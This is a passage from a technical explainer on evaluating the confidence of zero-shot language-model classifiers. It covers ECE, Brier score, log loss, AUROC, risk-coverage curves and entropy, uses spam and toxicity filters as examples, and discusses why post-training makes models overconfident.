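The score is off by 35 percentage points on the hard messages, where someone would most want to rely on it. MCE shows this error only if the hard messages are grouped separately. If one group covers all scores from 0.9 to 1.0, its average confidence is 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.96, so MCE is also 0.035. Computing ECE separately for the hard messages is safer, but it requires a way to identify them without looking at the score.

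A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give the same score to messages that differ in how likely they are to be spam. Suppose 100 messages have P(spam) = 0.8, and 80 of them are spam. Fifty are parcel messages, all spam, and 50 are shop newsletters, of which 30 are spam. The score is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides the loss from bad decisions into two parts. Correcting the scores can remove the part caused by miscalibration, but no correction based on the score alone can remove the part caused by differences among cases with the same score.

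A useful baseline for judging a reported ECE is a filter that returns only 0 or 1. Its ECE equals its error rate, because its confidence is always 1 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore the share of wrong labels. The ECE on P(spam) is the same, since each wrong label adds 1/N to the total. This is why accuracy and ECE add up to 1 in the label-only row of Cook and Song's comparison.

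An ECE of 0.03 is therefore impressive for a filter that is wrong 20% of the time, but a filter that is wrong 3% of the time would get the same ECE if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The filter with the 100 hard messages has an error rate of 4%, so its ECE of 0.035 is only slightly better than the 0.04 it would get that way.

### Bins and sample size

In the twenty-message example, the filter returned only four values, so it was obvious how to group the messages. Scores based on token probabilities rarely repeat, so researchers have to sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The result depends on the number of bins and the number of messages.

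With few messages per bin, chance alone produces gaps. If ten messages each have a 50% chance of being spam, the observed share will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.16. ECE counts gaps in either direction as errors, so these chance gaps don't cancel. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value is about K / (6n) instead of 0, where K is the number of equal bins and n is the number of messages. With ten bins and 100 messages, this is 0.017, equivalent to a typical gap of 0.13. With 1,000 messages, the typical gap is still 0.04.

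Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains 50 messages scored 0.72, of which 41 are spam, and 50 scored 0.78, of which 34 are spam. The average score is 0.75 and 75 of the 100 messages are spam, so the bin shows no gap. But the scores are 10 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second.

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins, rankECE. It takes three steps:

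1. Sort the messages by score.
2. For each message, subtract the score from the outcome, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.
3. Multiply each difference by that of the next message in the list, add up the products and divide by the number of messages.

For a calibrated filter, the products of neighbouring differences average zero. If 80% of the messages near a score of 0.9 are spam, neighbouring differences both average −0.1, and their product averages 0.01, the square of the gap between the score and the spam rate. The basic version assumes no two scores are equal, but the paper extends it to ties.

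Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four sentiment classifiers from the BERT family, using samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews and an estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. The binned measure was too high at every sample size when it used one bin for every 20 reviews, as the formula predicts, because K / (6n) is then always 1/120. Ten bins worked well for two classifiers but not for the other two, while rankECE was closer to the reference for all four.

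No method can estimate ECE reliably for every possible classifier. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show that an estimate can be guaranteed reliable for any kind of data only if the scores take a limited number of distinct values. The round numbers that language models write out usually meet this condition, so researchers can group answers by exact score instead of using bins.

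### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins at all. If pᵢ is P(spam) for message i, and yᵢ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the twenty messages it is 0.142. With two classes, P(spam) and the confidence in the chosen label give the same value, so the cancellation that affects ECE does not occur.

When all the scores within each group are equal, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. With o for the overall share of spam,

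Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₘ(sₘ − oₘ)² − (1/N) Σ nₘ(oₘ − o)² + o(1 − o)

- The first sum is the calibration error, which is 0 for a calibrated filter. Here it is 0.017.
- The second is the resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in their share of spam. Here it is 0.085.
- The last term depends only on the base rate. With 6 spam messages among 20, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

The Brier score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.017 − 0.085 + 0.210 = 0.142. Replacing each score with the observed share of spam in its group would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.125. A filter that always returned 0.30 would also have no calibration error, and therefore a perfect ECE, but its resolution would be 0 and its Brier score would be worse, at 0.210.

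Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, uses logarithms instead of squares:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The log loss is 0.443 for the twenty messages, compared with 0.611 for a filter that always returns 0.30. Log loss and squared error differ most on confident mistakes. If a filter raises P(spam) for a legitimate message from 0.99 to 0.999, the squared error barely changes, from 0.98 to 1.00, but the log loss for that message rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At P(spam) = 1, the log loss is infinite. Ten sampled answers that all agree on the wrong label make a filter's log loss infinite, so scores obtained by sampling need to be kept slightly away from 0 and 1 before log loss is calculated.

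Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If a message has an 80% chance of being spam, reporting 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.16, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. With absolute error, the expected values are 0.32 for a report of 0.8 and 0.20 for a report of 1, so a forecaster gets a better score by exaggerating.

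Ferrer and Ramos also connect log loss and the Brier score to decisions. Each score is the penalty for acting on the probabilities, averaged over all possible cutoffs. When penalties are scaled in the same way, log loss weights every cutoff equally, while the Brier score gives most weight to cutoffs near 0.5 and hardly any to those near 0 or 1. Log loss is therefore more informative for a filter that deletes mail when P(spam) exceeds 0.999.

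Raw values of either score are hard to interpret because they depend on the base rate. Ferrer and Ramos divide them by the score of a classifier that ignores the text and always returns the base rate, so a value above 1 is worse than that baseline. The twenty-message filter has a normalised Brier score of 0.142 / 0.210 = 0.68. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a normalised log loss of 1.073 on film reviews with four examples in its prompt, so its uncorrected probabilities were worse than the base rate alone. Correcting them lowered the figure to 0.404.

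### The dispute over ECE

Ferrer and Ramos think researchers should stop using ECE to compare classifiers or to decide whether one is safe to use. Calibration is only part of what makes a probability useful, so papers that report ECE also have to report accuracy or AUROC. If one classifier has lower ECE and another has higher accuracy, those two metrics aren't enough to choose between them. A proper scoring rule combines calibration and the ability to separate the classes in one number.

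Their results include cases where ECE is misleading. The speaker system with an ECE of 0.086 had a normalised log loss of 1.966, almost twice that of a system that ignores the recordings. Correcting its probabilities reduced the loss to 0.008, so nearly all of it was due to miscalibration, which few people would guess from the ECE. In another comparison, choosing the better-calibrated of two image classifiers would have meant choosing the worse one. Its normalised log loss was 0.101 after its probabilities were corrected, while the other classifier's was 0.092 without correction.

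A similar conflict appears in the results of Tian and colleagues (2023), who argued for written confidence. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, point out that written confidence had the best ECE on the trivia questions, but the models' original probabilities had the best Brier score. They attribute this to a loss of discrimination in the written confidence, and would choose the original probabilities.

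Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration measures only to decide, during development, whether to add a correction step. Even for that, they prefer a measure they call calibration loss, which is how much a proper score falls when the step is added. For the twenty messages it would be 0.142 − 0.125 = 0.017, or 12% of the Brier score. However, they would fit the correction on other messages, because fitting it on the test messages exaggerates the gain.

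The best argument for keeping ECE is that it limits how much a user can lose by taking the scores at face value. Rossellini and colleagues consider a user who acts whenever the score reaches a cutoff τ. A false alarm costs τ and a missed case costs 1 − τ, which makes τ the right cutoff for true probabilities. They prove that

cost of trusting the scores − lowest cost possible with the same scores ≤ ECE

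ECE limits how far a user's loss from misclassified messages can exceed the lowest possible loss, which is that of someone who knows the true share of spam at every score. This limit holds for every cutoff, so one published ECE is useful to people who weigh missed spam and wrongly blocked messages very differently. A Brier score of 0.14 provides no such limit, since it may reflect messages that are hard to classify, poorly calibrated probabilities, or both.

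For a spam filter, the guarantee requires the ECE on P(spam). With the earlier filter, whose chosen-label ECE was 0, a user with a cutoff of 0.85 blocks the 100 messages at P(spam) = 0.9. Twenty of these are legitimate, so the loss is 20 × 0.85 = 17. Letting all 100 through would have given a loss of only 80 × 0.15 = 12. The excess loss is 5 over 200 messages, or 0.025 per message, which is within the ECE on P(spam) of 0.1 but exceeds the chosen-label ECE of 0.

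*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the limit can be very loose. Suppose the ECE on P(spam) is 0.02. At a cutoff of 0.9, a missed spam message counts as a loss of 0.1, so the user loses at most the equivalent of one missed spam message for every five messages received. At a cutoff of 0.999, a missed spam message counts as a loss of only 0.001, so the limit rises to 20 missed spam messages for every message received. That limit offers no protection, because even letting every message through would miss at most one spam message per message received.

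ECE is also hard to estimate from a sample, which weakens the argument further. Rossellini and colleagues propose an alternative, the cutoff calibration error. For each range of scores, one adds up the differences between outcome and score for the messages in that range and divides by the total number of messages in the sample. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value across all ranges. The loss is at most twice this value when compared with a user who may move the cutoff but always treats a higher score as a stronger reason to block. This comparison is reasonable because a user who blocks messages scored 0.6 would also block those scored 0.8.

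Researchers can estimate the cutoff error for any classifier, but the formal guarantee is weak for samples of ordinary size. Under the paper's formula, they need about 200,000 labelled messages to guarantee with 95% certainty that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, although the estimate may be much more accurate in practice. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) offers another measure, intended to be easy to estimate and useful for decisions, so theorists have not yet settled on a replacement.

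Ferrer and Ramos have the better argument about how to choose between two filters, and the choice should be based on the Brier score or log loss. ECE on P(spam) is still useful to someone who has already chosen a filter and wants to know how far to trust its probabilities, as long as the error rate appears next to it.

### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC measures ranking alone. If S₁ is the score of a random case from one group and S₀ that of a random case from the other,

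AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Of the twenty messages, 6 are spam and 14 are legitimate, which gives 84 pairs of one spam and one legitimate message. P(spam) is higher for the spam message in 74 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC for separating spam from legitimate mail is 0.88. The AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones uses confidence as the score. There are 16 right labels and 4 wrong ones, which gives 64 pairs. The right label has the higher confidence in 46 of them, again counting ties as half, so this AUROC is 0.72. Both figures describe the same filter, and "AUROC" in a paper may refer to either.

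A risk–coverage curve is more useful to someone who plans to hand uncertain messages to a person. For each confidence cutoff t,

coverage(t) = share of messages with confidence of at least t

risk(t) = share of wrong labels among those messages

If the example filter acts on every message, coverage is 100% and risk is 20%. If it acts only at confidence 0.9, coverage is 60% and risk is 1/12, or about 8%. Some papers plot the same information as an accuracy–rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the messages the filter acts on against the share it hands over. The area under that curve (AUARC) summarises it, and higher is better.

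### When scores take only a few values

The example filter's confidence is always 0.7 or 0.9, so its curve has only two real points and no cutoff gives 80% coverage. The same thing happens with real models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews and write its confidence as a percentage. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Handing over 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Getting above 98% meant moving to the next available cutoff, which required handing over 39.7%.

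The area under the curve depends on how one fills in such gaps. Many researchers draw a straight line from one point to the next. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps, which keep the accuracy at its previous value until the next cutoff. For the example filter, the area is 0.92 with straight lines and 0.87 with steps.

The difference is greatest when every message gets the same score. Suppose a filter is right 80% of the time and always returns confidence 0.95. Its curve has only one measured point, an accuracy of 0.80 with nothing handed over, and a second point set by convention, an accuracy of 1 with everything handed over. Joining the two with a straight line gives an area of 0.90, while steps give 0.80. A filter of the same accuracy with many different but random scores gets about 0.80 by either method. With straight lines, a filter therefore gets a larger area by giving every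 message the same score than by scoring messages at random.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score from Qwen3-32B on four datasets: two on film reviews, one on product searches and one on question topics. The table gives the average AUARC, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
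| Written percentage | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Two guesses, each with a percentage | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four written percentages | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Counting sampled answers falls from first place to last. Four samples allow very few distinct scores, so most of the curve is filled gaps. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so their result is the same either way. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which no token probabilities were available, counting samples also falls from first of four methods to last.

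Step interpolation is the right choice for a user who sets a fixed cutoff, since that user can only reach the real points on the curve. Picking messages at random from a tied group would reach the points in between, but for a filter that gives every message the same score, accuracy would stay at 0.80, far below the straight line. An AUARC for written or sampled confidence therefore means little unless the paper also gives the interpolation method. The ranking of confidence scores also depends on the measure. With step interpolation, token probabilities had a higher AUARC than written percentages, but written percentages had the higher AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, 0.661 against 0.623. Cook and Song found the reverse with their models and datasets.

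Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to get finer scores from written percentages. Instead of taking "95" at face value, they use the probabilities of all ten digits at each position:

confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Suppose the model gives 0.8 to "9" and 0.2 to "8" as the tens digit, and 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "0" as the units digit. The confidence is then 88 + 4.5 = 92.5%. On the 872 film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy required handing over only 28.1% of them. Across the four datasets, AUARC with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736. ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so there were more cutoffs to choose from but the scores were no better calibrated. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models for which written confidence is the only option.

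## What entropy says about errors

While confidence uses only the probability of the chosen label, entropy measures how spread out the probabilities of all the labels are. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. For two labels, with p standing for P(spam), the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Error rate if calibrated |
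|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 1% |

An entropy of 0.469 bits corresponds to a 10% error rate, though it is easy to misread as 47%. Entropy also isn't proportional to the error rate. When confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the error rate falls by ten percentage points but entropy barely changes. When confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the error rate falls by nine points and entropy falls by more than 80%.

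### With two labels, entropy adds no ranking information

Let c be the confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p. Swapping the two labels leaves the entropy unchanged, so it depends only on c. Its slope is

dH/dc = log₂((1 − c) / c)

This is negative whenever c is above 0.5, so entropy falls as confidence rises. Sorting messages from lowest to highest entropy therefore gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest confidence. The two scores have the same AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones, and the same risk–coverage curve. Handing over every message with entropy above 0.469 bits is the same as handing over every message with confidence below 0.9.

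Entropy also doesn't show which label is more likely. A message with P(spam) = 0.04 has the same entropy as one with P(spam) = 0.96, so entropy alone can't separate spam from legitimate mail.

Other formulas have the same limit. In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three conventional classifiers, rather than zero-shot ones, on text messages and emails. They used entropy and five other uncertainty scores to reject doubtful predictions, with cutoffs that caught 95% of the errors. The six scores rejected almost the same messages because they were all calculated from the same single output.

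Zhang and colleagues used new information by comparing the words that had driven a prediction with the words behind correct predictions. For messages that a logistic regression had labelled as spam, this separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.976, better than the scores based on its output. For messages labelled as legitimate, the output-based scores tended to do better.

### Three labels

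With three or more labels, entropy and confidence can disagree. Suppose the filter also has a class for promotions.

| Message | Spam | Promotion | Legitimate | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.37 |

Message A has lower confidence than B, but B has higher entropy because its remaining probability is spread over two labels. If the probabilities are accurate, the label *spam* is wrong for 50% of messages like A and 40% of messages like B, so confidence correctly ranks A as more likely to be mislabeled.

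Whenever a model's probabilities are correct, the chance of an error is exactly 1 minus the confidence, and no other score computed from the same probabilities can rank messages better by their risk of error. Entropy can rank them better than confidence only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that favors it, for instance if the top probability is always too high but the spread over the other labels still reflects how hard the message is. Whether this happens with a given model has to be tested.

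### What average entropy implies about the error rate

If a two-label filter is calibrated, its average entropy H̄ puts limits on its error rate E. Let e = 1 − c be the chance that a message's label is wrong, which is at most 0.5. For a calibrated filter, E is the average of e over all messages.

The upper limit follows from the shape of the entropy curve. H(e) rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 at e = 0.5 and bends downwards, so it never falls below the straight line 2e between those points. Each message therefore has e ≤ H(e) / 2, and averaging gives

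E ≤ H̄ / 2

The lower limit follows from the same bend. For a curve that bends downwards, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, so H̄ ≤ H(E). If H⁻¹ is the inverse of binary entropy between 0 and 0.5, then

E ≥ H⁻¹(H̄)

| Average entropy (bits) | Lowest error rate if calibrated | Highest error rate if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
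| 0.8 | 24% | 40% |

At 0.05 bits, a filter reaches the lower limit if every message has a confidence of about 0.994, and the upper limit if 5% of messages have a confidence of 0.5 and the rest have a confidence of 1. With more than two labels, the upper limit stays the same and the lower one falls slightly, to about 0.5% for three labels at 0.05 bits.

A filter with an average entropy of 0.05 bits and an error rate of 20% is therefore miscalibrated, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Blunt, the filter from the first section, also fails this test. Its confidence was always 0.99, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits. A calibrated filter with that entropy would have an error rate of at most 4%, but 10% of Blunt's labels were wrong.

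Passing the test is only weak evidence that a filter is calibrated. If every message has a confidence of 0.994 and 2% of the labels are wrong, the error rate is within the entropy limits but more than three times what the confidence implies. Anyone who has the confidence scores can use a stricter test, because a calibrated filter's error rate must equal 1 minus its average confidence. The entropy limits are mainly useful for judging a published result that gives the average entropy but not the average confidence.

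### Entropy calibration

A different comparison sets entropy against log loss instead of the error rate. A model is entropy calibrated if

average entropy = average log loss

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) relates entropy calibration to ordinary calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often its chosen label is right. A model's entropy is the average log loss it would have if its probabilities were true, so entropy calibration compares that expected loss with the actual loss.

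For two labels, the difference has a simple form. Let r be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the entropy of a message from its log loss, both in bits, leaves

log loss − entropy = (c − r) × log₂(c / (1 − c))

The average of c − r is the filter's overconfidence. The gap between log loss and entropy therefore also measures overconfidence, but gives more weight to messages with high confidence. Blunt's average entropy is 0.081 bits and its log loss is 0.677 bits, more than eight times as much.

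If a two-label filter's confidence is calibrated at every level, the filter is also entropy calibrated. An entropy-calibrated filter can still be miscalibrated at some levels, because errors can cancel. The twenty-message example in the previous section had an average entropy of 0.634 bits and a log loss of 0.639 bits (0.443 before conversion from natural logarithms), so it was almost perfectly entropy calibrated, although its ECE on P(spam) was 0.12. The filter was slightly underconfident at 0.9 and overconfident at 0.7, and these errors nearly cancelled because the measure gives more weight to high confidence. Cao and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires average entropy and log loss to match within each group of inputs with the same entropy, but they study the overall average.

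The experiments also tested generated text, not classification. Open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. Before instruction tuning, the models' entropy was higher than their log loss on human-written text, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer because the models' earlier mistakes became part of their input. Larger models were hardly better on the passages and stories. Instruction tuning usually lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. A filter that picks one label doesn't generate long text in which mistakes can build up, so these results don't show whether its confidence is too high or too low.

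### Labels, vocabulary or repeated samples

Entropy can be calculated over at least three distributions, and the results can be very different for the same message. In the earlier example of the parcel message, the model assigned a probability of 0.62 to "spam", 0.02 to "legitimate" and 0.36 to other openings.

Entropy over the labels uses only the first two probabilities, rescaled to 0.97 and 0.03, and comes to 0.20 bits. The limits on the error rate apply to this entropy because it measures uncertainty about the answer.

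Entropy over the whole vocabulary also depends on how probability is spread over the other openings. If all of the remaining 0.36 belongs to the word "This", the entropy is 1.07 bits. If it is spread evenly over 36 tokens, the entropy is 2.93 bits. Most of this uncertainty is about how the reply will begin rather than whether the message is spam, so the entropy can be high even when one label is much more probable than the other. Cook and Song, for example, saw models open their answers with bullet points, "Answer:" or markdown formatting.

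Entropy over repeated samples is calculated from the share of runs that return each label. If nine of ten runs return *spam*, the entropy is 0.469 bits. If all ten do, it is zero, even if the model was uncertain. Small samples also underestimate entropy on average. If the true probability of *spam* is 0.9, ten runs give an average entropy of about 0.38 bits instead of 0.469. With two labels and ten runs, the entropy can take only six values.

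Researchers who study false statements in generated text often use a variant called semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning so that two wordings of the same answer count as one. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy always requires several samples. In classification, all answers with the same label have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is essentially the entropy of the sampled labels.

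The same paper describes using a separate open-weight model to compute the entropy of the text when a classifier's token probabilities are unavailable. That entropy measures the separate model's uncertainty, so for a spam filter built on GPT-6 Astra, it would not measure Astra's uncertainty.

### Disagreement among people and costly decisions

Even when it is clear which distribution is meant, its entropy could track either the chance of an error or disagreement among people. Baan and colleagues distinguish these two readings. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (October 2026), Yadav tested which one a classifier's uncertainty tracks.

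The study used 142,658 online comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of people who called each comment toxic. The study deliberately included many comments on which people disagreed. The paper does not name the classifier, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. One was about whether the comment was toxic, six were about particular kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets.

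Yadav compared two uncertainty scores. The first, 1 − |2p − 1|, measures how close the main answer is to 0.5. It equals 2(1 − c), so it ranks comments in the same order as the main answer's entropy. The second is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity.

One test was to find the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most. The other was to choose which comments to send to a human moderator. In this second test, leaving a toxic comment up carried a penalty of 5, removing a harmless one a penalty of 1, and sending a comment to a moderator a penalty of 0.5. The share of people who called a comment toxic served as the probability that it was toxic. The cost column gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, with these penalties in place of errors.

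| Order of comments | AUROC for finding disagreement | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the main answer to 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Average entropy of six answers | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.546 |

The main answer's uncertainty was useless for finding disagreement but better for reducing costs. The average entropy of the six answers was better for finding disagreement but worse for reducing costs. The results can differ because a review is not always worthwhile when people disagree. If half of people call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as asking a moderator, so the review saves nothing.

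But the main answer reduced costs partly by luck. With these costs, removal becomes the less costly automatic action once the probability of toxicity exceeds 1/6, or 0.167. The model overestimated toxicity so much that an answer of 0.5 corresponded to only about 0.24 after correction, which happens to be close to that threshold. When Yadav corrected the probabilities before sending the comments closest to 0.5 for review, the result was 0.554, slightly worse than a random order. The average entropy of the six answers also did better than the main answer when a missed toxic comment cost only twice as much as a wrongful removal.

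The same problem affects spam filters, since entropy always peaks at a probability of 0.5, however harmful each kind of error is. If letting spam through counts as a loss of 1 and blocking a legitimate message as a loss of 9, a message with a calibrated P(spam) of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.5 when the filter lets it through. A message at 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.9 whether the filter blocks it or not. A person's time is better spent on the second message, although its entropy is less than half that of the first. Yadav recommends ranking by this expected loss when calibrated probabilities are available.

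The study also found that, in a random sample of comments, when the model gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, only 49% of people on average agreed. So 0.97 is far too high as an estimate of the share of people who object, but the 49% average doesn't give the model's error rate, which depends on how the objections are spread across comments. If 49% of people objected to every such comment, the majority would call each one harmless and the model would always be wrong. If 98% of people objected to half of the comments and nobody objected to the rest, the average would also be 49%, but the model would be right half the time.

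Asking several questions also did not always help. On 7,599 comments from another dataset, about hate speech, the average entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 for finding disagreement. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets did no better on the original data. For Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, the main answer's uncertainty predicted disagreement better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.68. A spam filter could ask separate questions about, say, payment demands and unwanted advertising, but the entropy of the answers would reveal disagreement only if people differ on those points.

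### Direct tests of entropy against errors

Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) did not test entropy in their early comparison of uncertainty scores for zero-shot classification, *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Flan-UL2, an open-weight Google model, to label the stance, ideology or framing of texts. They then checked the least certain labels first and measured how quickly this uncovered the errors, on a scale where random order scores about 50.

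| Score | Average over three models and three tasks |
|---|---|
| Written number from 0 to 100 | 55.0 |
| Written grade | 55.6 |
| Probability of the top token | 57.9 |
| Gap between the two highest log-probabilities | 64.2 |
| Sum of that gap over the models that agree | 66.8 |

Farr and colleagues mention entropy only in their review of earlier work, but the fourth score is closely related to it. With two labels, this score is the gap ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the top label's share of the two labels' combined probability, and it ranks messages exactly as label entropy does. It also matters whether a score uses probabilities over all tokens or only over the labels. On the ideology task, GPT-4o's top-token probability scored 42.4, worse than a random order, while the gap between its top two labels scored 63.3. Farr and colleagues report that GPT-4o often gave its chosen token a low probability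 even when the task seemed easy for it. Comparing only the labels removes the effect of probability that went to other tokens.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured how well ranking answers by entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. The answers came from six open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which sorted published medical case reports into seven classes.

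| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy for finding errors | Error rate after dropping the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 46% | 0.760 | 48% |
| Written probabilities | 54% | 0.695 | 40% |
| Eight differently worded prompts | 52% | 0.694 | 42% |
| Repeated samples | 77% | 0.584 | 21% |

Entropy over the label probabilities was clearly informative, though the models were wrong more than half the time. Repeated sampling gave the most accurate answers but the least informative entropy. Dropping the most uncertain fifth of those answers cut the error rate only from 23% to 21%, while dropping the same number of answers, all of them wrong, would have cut it to about 4%. One likely reason is the low sampling temperature of 0.2. At that setting, if there are only two possible labels, one with a probability of 0.8 comes up more than 99.9% of the time.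 The samples therefore nearly always agree, and when they do, the entropy is zero.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a slower method, in which the model writes invented case reports for each diagnosis and the program compares them with the real report. The entropy of the resulting probabilities had an AUROC of 0.923, and accuracy rose to 96%. The improvement came from new evidence about the text, as it did with the word patterns of Zhang and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues did not compare entropy with confidence computed from the same probabilities, so their results don't show whether entropy is the better score when there are seven labels.

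How well entropy flags errors may also depend on the type of question. In tests on question answering, *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy flagged errors much better when a question required little or no reasoning. It mainly detected missing knowledge. If a model misclassifies a spam message because of a faulty inference, its answer might therefore have low entropy, although the study did not test this kind of classification.

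A search found no test of entropy against errors in zero-shot spam filters. This gap matters less for a filter with only the labels *spam* and *legitimate*, because entropy over the labels would identify errors exactly as well as confidence does. Any AUROC measured for confidence therefore already applies to entropy. A new test would be informative for a filter with three or more labels, or for entropy over the vocabulary or over answers to several questions.

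## Why zero-shot classifiers tend to be overconfident

Language models often return confidence scores at or very near 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects, GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, according to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025). Of the proposed causes of overconfidence, the training that developers add after pretraining has the strongest evidence. Rescaling the label probabilities can also inflate confidence, but it has little effect when a model already puts nearly all its probability on the permitted labels. When a model reasons before giving a label, some kinds of confidence score get worse and others get better.

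### Training after pretraining

A base model is a language model that has had no training after pretraining. Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token, and log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving true probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that base models should be calibrated. If a model were right on only 60% of the answers it gave 70% confidence, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can predict its own answer before it starts to write.

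Most developers then add instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model earns a reward for answers that people would rate highly. Rewards favour different probabilities from log loss. Suppose 70% of messages like the parcel message are spam, the model answers "spam" with probability q, and each right label earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

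The expected reward is highest at q = 1, while log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Reward training therefore pushes P(spam) towards 1 even when the evidence supports only 0.7. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) expect a similar effect from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, whatever their true frequencies.

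Common scoring rules also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

In a quick experiment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. With two labels, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86. Since the same temperature worked on all the tests, the training seems mainly to have made the model's probabilities too extreme. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature can't fix. Later papers often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as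 further evidence that post-training harms calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. It tested the tuned versions with the same plain prompt as the base versions, and again in the chat format, which separates the user's turn from the model's. The table shows the ECE over the probabilities of all four answer options.

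| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
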